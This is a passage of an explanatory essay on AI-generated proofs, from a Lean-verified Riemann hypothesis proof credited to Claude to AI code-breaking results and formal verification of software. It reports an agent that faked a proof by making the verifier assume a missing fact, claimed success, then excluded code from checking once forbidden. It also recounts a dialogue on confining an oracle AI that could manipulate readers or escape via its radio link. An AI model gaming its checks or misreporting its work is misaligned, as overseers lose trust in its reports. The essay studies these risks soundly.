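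    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6, … nor the number 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Mathlib gives zeta an artificial value there, the only point where zeta is normally undefined, much as it gives a value to division by zero. Specialists in number theory and in Lean had vetted this definition long before anyone had a proof to check against it.

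Compiling the code mostly required computing power. The release contained 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled it first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, and within a day dozens of people had done so and obtained the same export. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Sutherland's public log of his checks includes an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection, which reproduced the export byte for byte. The export is more than 61.5 billion bytes long, so a random hardware fault is very unlikely to explain the agreement.

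To check that the code proved the right theorem, the Lean community wrote a new file that imported only Mathlib and contained only the statement. Two tools, Comparator and the comparison function of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. This rules out a changed definition in his library. Sutherland also listed the axioms and found only the standard three, so no file had assumed the Riemann hypothesis or left a gap in the proof. He then used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because a wrongly stated theorem would probably not imply them.

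Sutherland used several checkers to address the last question, about bugs in the kernel. He ran the export through nanoda, written in Rust, which accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and through con-leche, which took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, checked the files one at a time. Five files hit its limit on the number of steps but passed when he raised it.

According to the joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), con-leche and another checker, con-ron, each have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The other checkers have no such proof. It addresses the weakness of using several kernels, which is that a flaw in Lean's logic could make every kernel that implements it faithfully accept false proofs. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but the joint statement does not. Relying on the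 guarantee still requires trusting that set theory is consistent, that whatever checked the soundness proof worked correctly, and that the compiled checker behaves like the program in the proof.

The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But according to *Гипотеза Римана*, a report on the Russian site iXBT, Sutherland's log still listed his own run of that kernel on the full export as unfinished on November 22. Other people may have finished the full run before he did, and the kernel had already accepted every file separately during compilation. Independent checkers had also accepted the same export, so the delay is a poor reason to doubt the result.

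Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". That seems right for the proof. An error would have to get past kernels with different code and checkers that have been proved sound, and the statement is a few lines that many experts have read. But the checks covered only the result, so they could not have revealed whether Claude stayed within its limits during the six weeks of searching.

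On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. People still have to judge those reports, because an AI model's objection can itself be wrong. The proof Alpöge released had passed every check that people could think of, though nobody had read it from beginning to end.

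### How general the result is, and the prize

Alpöge's library also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis. A *Dirichlet L-function* resembles the zeta function but gives the terms of the sum a repeating pattern of coefficients. One of the simplest is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Number theorists use Dirichlet L-functions to study primes in particular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7. The generalized hypothesis places the zeros of these functions on the same line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Sutherland's log covers five main theorems, including this result for every Dirichlet L-function. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* cautions that the corresponding hypothesis is still open for other families of L-functions. The certification by the Lean and Mathlib communities covers only the original hypothesis.

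The Riemann hypothesis is another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, and the institute still listed it as unsolved on November 22. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic, but told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account of the proof for human readers.

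## What proved theorems are worth

Lean's kernel can establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it can't show how useful that knowledge is. AI researchers were arguing about this long before there was a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, wrote a short dialogue about a system that can only prove theorems. He called it the "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle", after the standard axioms of set theory. The two characters discuss the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them ends up granting that such a system might be safe but calls it useless for preventing a catastrophe.

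### From answering questions to a single bit

Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safer than one that acts. Bob, who works at MIRI, objects to each of her designs, and she responds with a more restricted one.

| Alice's design | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| An AI that only answers questions | Someone has to give it the goal of answering and doing nothing else, which is hard to define |
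| The same AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth | The currents in its circuits affect the radio waves, and it may think of tricks that people cannot |
| The same AI inside three layers of simulation, with no information about its hardware or about humans | It can manipulate whoever reads its answers, and it can learn a lot from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits, released at fixed times | If the bits decide between two policies, people cannot tell whether it chose the one that is better for them |
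| Proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which go to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | This might actually work, but it is useless |

Bob also worries from the start that a restricted AI may not be useful enough. An AI that can act in the world might protect people from other, more dangerous AIs. An oracle could do the same by writing the code for such an agent, but that oracle would be no easier to build safely than the agent itself. So each restriction has to add enough safety to make up for the usefulness it removes.

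The last design meets all four conditions for confinement and is much stricter than current practice. Anyone could download the 17 million lines of Levent Alpöge's proof, whereas Alice's oracle would give people only a 1, and the proof would be burned. They could trust the 1 even if the system were hostile, because a sound verifier never outputs 1 for an invalid proof. A 0 would not show that no proof exists, because the system might have failed to find one or withheld one it found.

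Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob's case against her rests on three premises:

- People rarely know which theorem they need. MIRI's researchers spent most of their time thinking up theorems, and they were almost never stuck for more than a week on whether a particular one was provable. With the oracle, Bob says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month.
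- General progress in mathematics is too diffuse. It adds one more contribution to a large pool, and no single contribution is likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- An oracle that may suggest theorems is no longer safe. If it outlined a design for an AI and proved something about it, the design could contain a trap that the theorem does not mention.

### Knowing which theorem to ask for

A forum post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, gives twenty replies to the claim that a prover would be no help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The post's imaginary oracle is far more capable than Alice's. It takes a problem stated about as carefully as an olympiad question, writes the formal statement itself, proves it and summarizes the proof for people. It also accepts requests to find an object with a given property. The post's requests include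 an encryption scheme that quantum computers cannot break, a better AI chip, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", a proof of the Collatz conjecture, and a proof or disproof of the existence of God.

Most commenters were unimpressed, and their main complaint, that many of the items are not statements in formal logic, supports Bob. One doubted that any theorem would let people make money on the stock market, and added that even if one did, the hard part would be finding out which theorem to prove. Another pointed out that a theorem prover normally receives its problem already formalized, so the imaginary oracle does much of its work before any proving starts. The author conceded that only two or three of the twenty uses were practical in the near future, but maintained that this was still more than none.

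The Collatz conjecture shows why the list is so short. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Stating this takes a line or two of Lean, but the author could only hope that a proof would require new mathematics and that some of it would help with alignment. A provably honest chatbot would be useful immediately, but nobody has a formal definition of "honest" that covers what people mean by it.

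The encryption scheme is an exception. Cryptographers have worked with formal definitions of security for decades and know quite well which theorems they want. Programmers can often state exactly what a program must never do. Mathematicians keep long lists of open problems, such as the Erdős problems that AI systems have been working through. Bob's premise therefore seems true of MIRI's research, which was trying to find the right concepts for a young subject, but false as a general claim about where proofs are useful.

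### What changed when the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem

Bob's own example can now test his premise about diffuse progress. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* by plusbeauxjours quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London as saying that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these results became unconditional on November 20, 2026.

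One of them concerns the number of primes up to *x*. A standard estimate is li(*x*), the area under the curve 1/ln *t* from 0 to *x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than

√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a million, this allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is off by only 130. Nobody needed a proof to count that far. The proof guarantees the bound for numbers that no computer will ever reach.

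Evidence from smaller numbers can be badly misleading here. The estimate li(*x*) is never lower than the true count up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that the count overtakes it near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

A second example, from computing, is Gary Miller's 1976 test of whether a large number *n* is prime. The test raises a smaller number *a* to certain powers and checks the remainders on division by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainders always follow a particular pattern. If *n* is not prime, some *a* breaks the pattern, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that at least one such *a* is no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a 300-digit number, that means trying fewer than a million values, which a computer can do quickly. Kevin Buzzard said of such tests that "they seem to work," and a proof of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions makes that certain for Miller's. This changes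 very little in practice, because another fast test, known since 2002, needs no unproved assumption, and most software tries a few random values of *a* and accepts a tiny chance of error.

Some theorems still depend on unproved assumptions. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, and for a prime *p* the longest possible repeating block of 1/*p* has *p* − 1 digits. A conjecture by Emil Artin implies that infinitely many primes reach this maximum. Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture in 1967 by assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions that the verified theorems do not cover.

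A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change "nothing at all" in cryptography, according to the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). The RSA encryption system needs large random primes, and software finds them by picking random numbers until one is prime. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives a good enough estimate of how long this takes. Among numbers of about 1,024 bits, a typical size, roughly one in 710 is prime. The Riemann hypothesis only makes the estimate more precise.

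Attackers gain nothing from the proof either. Petar Boyvalenkov, who directs the Institute of Mathematics and Informatics of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, explains in Таралеж's *Как AI може да застраши дигиталната сигурност* that the hypothesis is about how many primes lie in a given range, while breaking RSA requires finding the factors of one particular number. He expects no direct practical effects, because everyone had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. That reasoning applies beyond cryptography, because a program doesn't need a proof to run. If a fast attack had depended on the hypothesis being true, people could have run it decades ago and seen that it worked.

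The mathematician Kit Yates grants in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) that the proof will not change many people's lives, but he compares its practical importance to that of understanding the atom before anyone had nuclear power. The comparison is reasonable, but it gives no date or particular application, and Bob would say this is what he means by "diffuse".

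Alice could answer that Bob's pool metaphor doesn't fit number theory, where a single theorem made hundreds of conditional results unconditional. She could add that her oracle would have done the same, since this requires only knowing that the hypothesis is true, and a 1 from the verifier would have been enough for that.

The larger hope for the proof depends on its contents. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Boyvalenkov also sees the real new value in the proof's ideas, which nobody can read yet and which Alice's thermite would have destroyed.

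### Correct proofs that are hard to learn from

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows how much knowing an answer can differ from understanding it. Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give mathematicians new tools for complicated fluid motion, and that this could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Engineers can't get better models just from knowing that a carefully chosen force can make a fluid blow up. They would need to know how the blow-up works and which parts of the construction apply elsewhere.

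The 166-page manuscript was little help with that in its first weeks. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how an idea in one place contributed to another. He thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper" and admitted that he also had to rush out his own AI-influenced results before he was happy with them.

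On September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, told NPR that the episode could have shown how people and AI can collaborate, but that human decisions had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle". He had no complaint about the proof's correctness, but in his view mathematicians wanted the understanding behind the answer as well as the answer itself.

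OpenAI responded on September 21 by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and publicize new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. The company said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue mathematics internally. Part of the dispute therefore remains unaddressed, since the speed of the Navier–Stokes run had helped make it a race.

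Terence Tao made the most general version of the complaint in a lecture at Caltech on October 9. According to The Indian Express, he argued that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harming the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate but aren't their destinations. While working on a famous problem, mathematicians try approaches that fail, prove partial results and develop techniques, and Tao thinks these are often worth more than the solution. If an AI system solves the problem first, people may have less reason to explore the area.

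It is hard to know how much exploration would stop. The Riemann hypothesis had guided number theory for 167 years, and mathematicians have already done most of the work it prompted. A problem posed last year has not had time to prompt much work, so if Tao is right, the damage would be greatest for new problems and young mathematicians. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had already "solved entire research programmes", which left junior researchers little time to adapt.

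This concern already applied to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released three days before Tao's lecture. They fell into 372 families of results, and OpenAI listed 300 of the 719 it had not withdrawn, or about 42%, as formalized in Lean. A single referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to read them all. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected to handing mathematicians a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expecting them to check it without pay. Formalizing the rest would partly answer that objection, because machines could do most of the checking, but it would not answer her other objection, that a theorem contributes little if nobody can understand why it is true.

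### Understanding can come later

Buzzard is much less troubled by proofs that nobody fully understands. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* he points out that mathematics already has them. In a paper with twenty authors, each may understand only one part, "and that's fine". The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, relied on computer programs to check thousands of cases that nobody could check by hand. Mathematicians gradually accepted it, especially after others produced a simpler proof, which also used a computer.

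Certainty can also be worth having when the theorem is old. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, newspapers celebrated it before a referee found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to fix. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a simplified version of the proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. This removed the possibility that another gap had gone unnoticed for thirty years, though it revealed nothing new about Fermat's equation.

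Reliable checking changes how people read, too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he now presumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic to be correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies back their claims with Lean certificates, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). A reader who no longer has to hunt for errors can spend the time looking for ideas. (The presumption is a little generous for any result without a Lean version, as the October withdrawals showed.)

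Explanations of both famous proofs have started to appear. Lei and Ren rewrote the central cancellation in the Navier–Stokes proof for human readers. Alpöge hopes to simplify and explain the Riemann proof himself, according to International Business Times. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a draft explanation out within two days of the release. On November 24, Tao's blog carried a guest post headed "G.R.H. Polymath". *Polymath* projects are open online collaborations in which many mathematicians work on one problem.

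So the complaint that people have learned nothing may apply only to the first few weeks. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom plusbeauxjours quotes, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. How soon someone does will depend partly on whether the 17 million lines contain a short argument. It is encouraging that Alpöge could describe the overall plan in four pages. But a proof could also consist mostly of separate cases with no shared reason, and then there might be little to explain.

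### A summary is not part of the proof

People who want to understand a long machine-written proof will often ask an AI system to summarize it, as Alpöge did for parts of his account. The kernel checked the terms in his Lean library but could not check English summaries of them.

Mistakes in such summaries are hard to spot. Tao told Live Science that weak mathematicians used to write badly too, emphasizing the wrong things, so experts could tell from the writing that something was off. AI systems have "broken that signal", because their arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. A summary of a valid proof could therefore give a persuasive but false reason for the theorem, and the Lean certificate would make people less likely to question it.

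A partial remedy is to tie the summary to the formal proof, as the account of Erdős problem 728 does with its table of lemmas. Readers can then confirm that Lean has accepted each lemma in the summary. The explanation of why the lemmas matter, or which one is the main idea, still depends on the writer's judgement.

Bob's premise is that an oracle becomes dangerous once it can suggest theorems. A system that picks one theorem out of a thousand equally welcome ones gives people about ten bits of information instead of one. A few pages of explanation contain tens of thousands of bits, in free text that people read to change their minds. Bob is right that the channel is much wider. A proof guarantees only the property in its statement, and anyone who builds the machine the oracle has described also gets every property the statement leaves out.

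Whether this matters depends on what people do with the theorem and whether the system has anything to gain. A lemma about the zeros of the zeta function gives a hostile system very little influence, while a blueprint for another AI could give it a great deal. Bob also assumes the system has lasting goals that it can pursue through its answers, but there is only weak evidence that today's provers have such goals. In a summary of a number theory proof, an honest error is more likely than a trap. But accurate text can also do harm without any manipulation.

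### A theorem that could break encryption

The number 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is large enough for a toy version of RSA. A bank publishes 8,051 and the number 5. A customer writes a message as a number *m* below 8,051, computes *m*⁵, divides it by 8,051 and sends the remainder. The bank raises that remainder to the power 3,149, divides the result by 8,051 and gets *m* as the remainder.

The bank keeps 3,149 secret. It finds this number by multiplying 83 − 1 by 97 − 1, which gives 7,872, and then looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 7,872. Anyone who can factor 8,051 can do the same and read the message. Real keys commonly have more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor those on existing computers.

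Suppose someone asks a prover for a program that factors large numbers quickly, with a proof that it always works and never takes more than a stated number of steps. All four conditions for confinement hold: the formal statement is fixed, the search stays inside Lean, the output is inert text, and the kernel accepts it. Yet anyone who copies the program out of the proof can read messages whose secrecy depends on RSA. The system has taken no unforeseen action, and the people who asked may have foreseen the answer.

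The harm comes from the program that the proof contains. The proof that the program is correct adds little to the danger, because an attacker can check any factorization with one multiplication. Alice's last design offers real protection in this case, since a 1 reveals that a fast method exists but not what it is.

A published proof can have the same limitation. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts at the brokerage K33 noted that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily show how to build an algorithm for solving these problems, and that the algorithm might be too slow to use. Even so, news that fast factoring was possible would set off a race between people trying to rediscover the method and people trying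 to replace RSA.

A milder version of this happened in November and December 2026, after AI systems had already made progress on breaking codes. According to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026), Anthropic announced in late July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a stronger attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. It had also sped up an attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither result threatened systems in use.

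On November 25 Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had results that would break some current cryptography, though he did not know what they were. Rumours of a fast factoring method spread, and he clarified that the results he was nearly sure of fell far short of that. Google published a new factoring algorithm that week, but Aaronson described it as important in theory and useless for breaking encryption. Zakura, a team that works on the cryptocurrency Zcash, told users to move their money out of an older part of the system. It cited the rumours and the Riemann proof, although the proof provides no method of attack.

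Twenty-one cryptographers then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess new attacks. There was no public evidence of a practical break as of November 29, when Otto (2026) reported on the group in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

The next day Anthropic released four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which uses problems about high-dimensional grids that mathematicians believe even quantum computers cannot solve quickly. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main one was a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind two American standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and it is much slower than existing attacks at real key sizes. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Anthropic had shown drafts to outside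 cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Elliot Glazer accused the company of causing needless panic by keeping a harmless result secret for weeks.

That criticism is fair for the published result, but there seem to have been other results. On December 2 three US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the statement referred to Anthropic's papers. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, had referred to companies in the plural and left its lattice standards unchanged. thezvi maintains that unpublished findings from both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026)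 saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

Changing them is expensive. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA asked operators of national security systems to list everywhere they rely on encryption, add new requirements to their purchasing, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update. Some of this work was already due because of quantum computers, but a few mathematical results made it more urgent without any AI system having to access anyone's network.

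New algorithms cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves might steal a code-breaking method from the company whose AI found it. So a company that receives a harmful answer has to protect it like any other dangerous secret, however well it confined the system that produced it. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies also expect such AI capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states, so others may find the same answer.

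Theorems can also help defenders. Three of Anthropic's four papers increased the company's confidence in another kind of lattice cryptography, and the review group asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how hard they had tried. Boyvalenkov thinks a method that breaks RSA overnight is unlikely but possible, and he mentions that someone could instead prove that no good enough factoring algorithm exists. If that theorem covered the key sizes people use, it would be valuable even to someone who learned only that the verifier had output a 1.

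## Proofs about software and about AI systems

A theorem about a program can change what computers do, unlike a theorem about prime numbers, which changes little outside mathematics. A *specification* is a formal description of what a program must do. A proof that the program satisfies it covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

### A sorting function and its specification

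The program below sorts a list of numbers the way many people sort a hand of cards. It sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number where it belongs.

```
def place (a : ℕ) : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | [] => [a]
  | b :: l => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: l else b :: place a l

def cardSort : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | [] => []
  | a :: l => place a (cardSort l)

theorem cardSort_correct (l : List ℕ) :
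    (cardSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (cardSort l).Perm l := by sorry
```

The theorem's statement is the specification. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number in the output is larger than any number after it. `Perm` means that the output is a permutation of the input, so each number appears as many times in the output as in the input. A proof to replace the `sorry` would show that `place` adds its number to an ordered list without disturbing the order or losing anything, then use induction on the length of the list.

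Suppose the author forgets the second clause and asks only for an ordered output. Then this program passes:

```
def emptySort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (l : List ℕ) :
    (emptySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

It throws its input away and returns an empty list, which has nothing in it to be out of order. Other incomplete specifications let other useless programs through:

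| What the specification requires | A program that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is a permutation of the input | Return the input unchanged |
| The output is in order and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros |
| The output is in order and every number in it occurs in the input, and vice versa | Sort the list but delete repeated numbers |

Even the full specification leaves out a lot, such as how long the program may take. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one satisfies both clauses. But 20 different numbers have 2.4 quintillion orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the program could take 77 years.

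### What verified software has delivered

The usual example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof that the code matches its specification, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. When the developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took them about a person-year. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that in a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

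Verified software can still have bugs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a library of verified cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. Bhargavan and his colleagues twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified support code, which accompany 135,000 lines generated from verified source. In his experience, large verified components have stayed free of bugs.

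Microsoft now verifies new algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and the Azure cloud service. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* described complete Lean proofs for two algorithms in preview versions of Windows: SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. Microsoft's staff, with help from AI agents, translate the public standard for each algorithm into Lean almost line by line. A tool called Aeneas translates the production code, written in Rust, into Lean. Agents write proofs that the code computes what the standard requires, and people review the specifications.

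Cryptography suits this method because experts have usually agreed on a precise standard before anyone writes the code. Apple has also published proofs for its own implementation of ML-KEM. Microsoft gives no cost figures, but it expects agents to repair proofs when the code changes, which was one of the expensive parts of seL4.

Amazon uses Lean to prove theorems about a model of Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, such as who may read a document. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of 1,673 lines in Lean with 5,714 lines of proof. One theorem is that if any rule forbids a request, Cedar denies it. The theorems do not cover the program that customers run, which is written separately in Rust and is over nine times as long as the model. Amazon feeds millions of random requests to both the model and the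 Rust program and looks for disagreements. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and testing uncovered another 21, some in parts that the model leaves out.

Pure mathematics can help with this kind of work. *Differential privacy* protects the people behind a published statistic by adding random noise to it. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a small ε means strong privacy. Badly generated noise has caused serious leaks. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a Lean project with over 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services uses its noise generators. One of the proofs relies on Fourier analysis, and the theorems it needed were already in Mathlib, a library that mathematicians had built for their own purposes.

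### Whether proof has become cheap

AI systems have recently become much better at writing proofs about programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a formal specification, usually allowing five attempts. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language with a largely automatic verifier), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

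Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested each step of the work separately on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best of their ten models, GPT-5.5, got these results with one attempt at each problem:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write a program from an English description | 97.51% |
| Write the formal specification | 57.16% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
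| Do all three from the English description | 6.76% |

A good specification has to reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones, so Xie and colleagues tested their own specifications on large numbers of wrong answers. This exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One, for a program that finds the first and last position of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

Five months later, proving was no longer the bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the benchmark's specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried every theorem first, cost about a third as much.

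The rise from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 drafts and revise them. But the extra attempts don't explain all of it. On the benchmark's original proof task, Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs on the first attempt, and 49 within ten attempts. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so it might have seen some of them. Serbanuta and colleagues verify software for customers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the result carries over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

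Real projects are also harder in other ways. *SeVerus* (2026) tested agents on tasks from six Rust projects and found that they succeeded less often and cost more when they had less of the surrounding proof.

Still, agents have helped to verify a whole operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. Their theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can only display "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in reply. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. It produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. That is far more than the 19 lines per line of code for seL4, partly because the proof deals with the individual steps of the processor. But agents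 wrote the proof and a proof assistant checked it, so nobody had to read it. People still planned the work and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) estimates that agents cut the human time needed for verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is based on one encryption scheme, which took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. The proof of that scheme ruled out errors such as overflows, but it did not show that the results were correct.

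The evidence suggests that proofs are now easy to produce when someone has already written a good specification. Without one, a high success rate can mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal requirement on their output. Every program from the paper's own system had such a requirement, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. The paper also illustrates how a requirement can be too weak. If a program that should return the largest number in a list is only required to return a non-negative number, it can pass verification by always returning 0.

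An agent may also weaken the check. When Philipp's agent could not prove something, it inserted a command that makes the verifier assume the missing fact, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. This is a small example of novel means, because the agent changed what the verifier examined. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented both tricks by letting agents edit only the proof, rejecting any change to the theorem, and checking the list of axioms.

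### The proposal to require proofs from AI systems

If proofs about programs are easy to produce, people could demand them from AI systems too. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that demanding such proofs is the only way people can be sure of controlling an AI more capable than they are. People can check a proof without trusting its author, even if the author is a superintelligent system.

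In their plan, AI systems first discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as *proof-carrying code*, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Finally, everyone adopts hardware that runs only such code. To stop a terrorist from making a virus, for example, DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people end up running will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. But the strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so the second step is still mostly a hope.

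*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For software that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows and how demand varies. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within certain limits.

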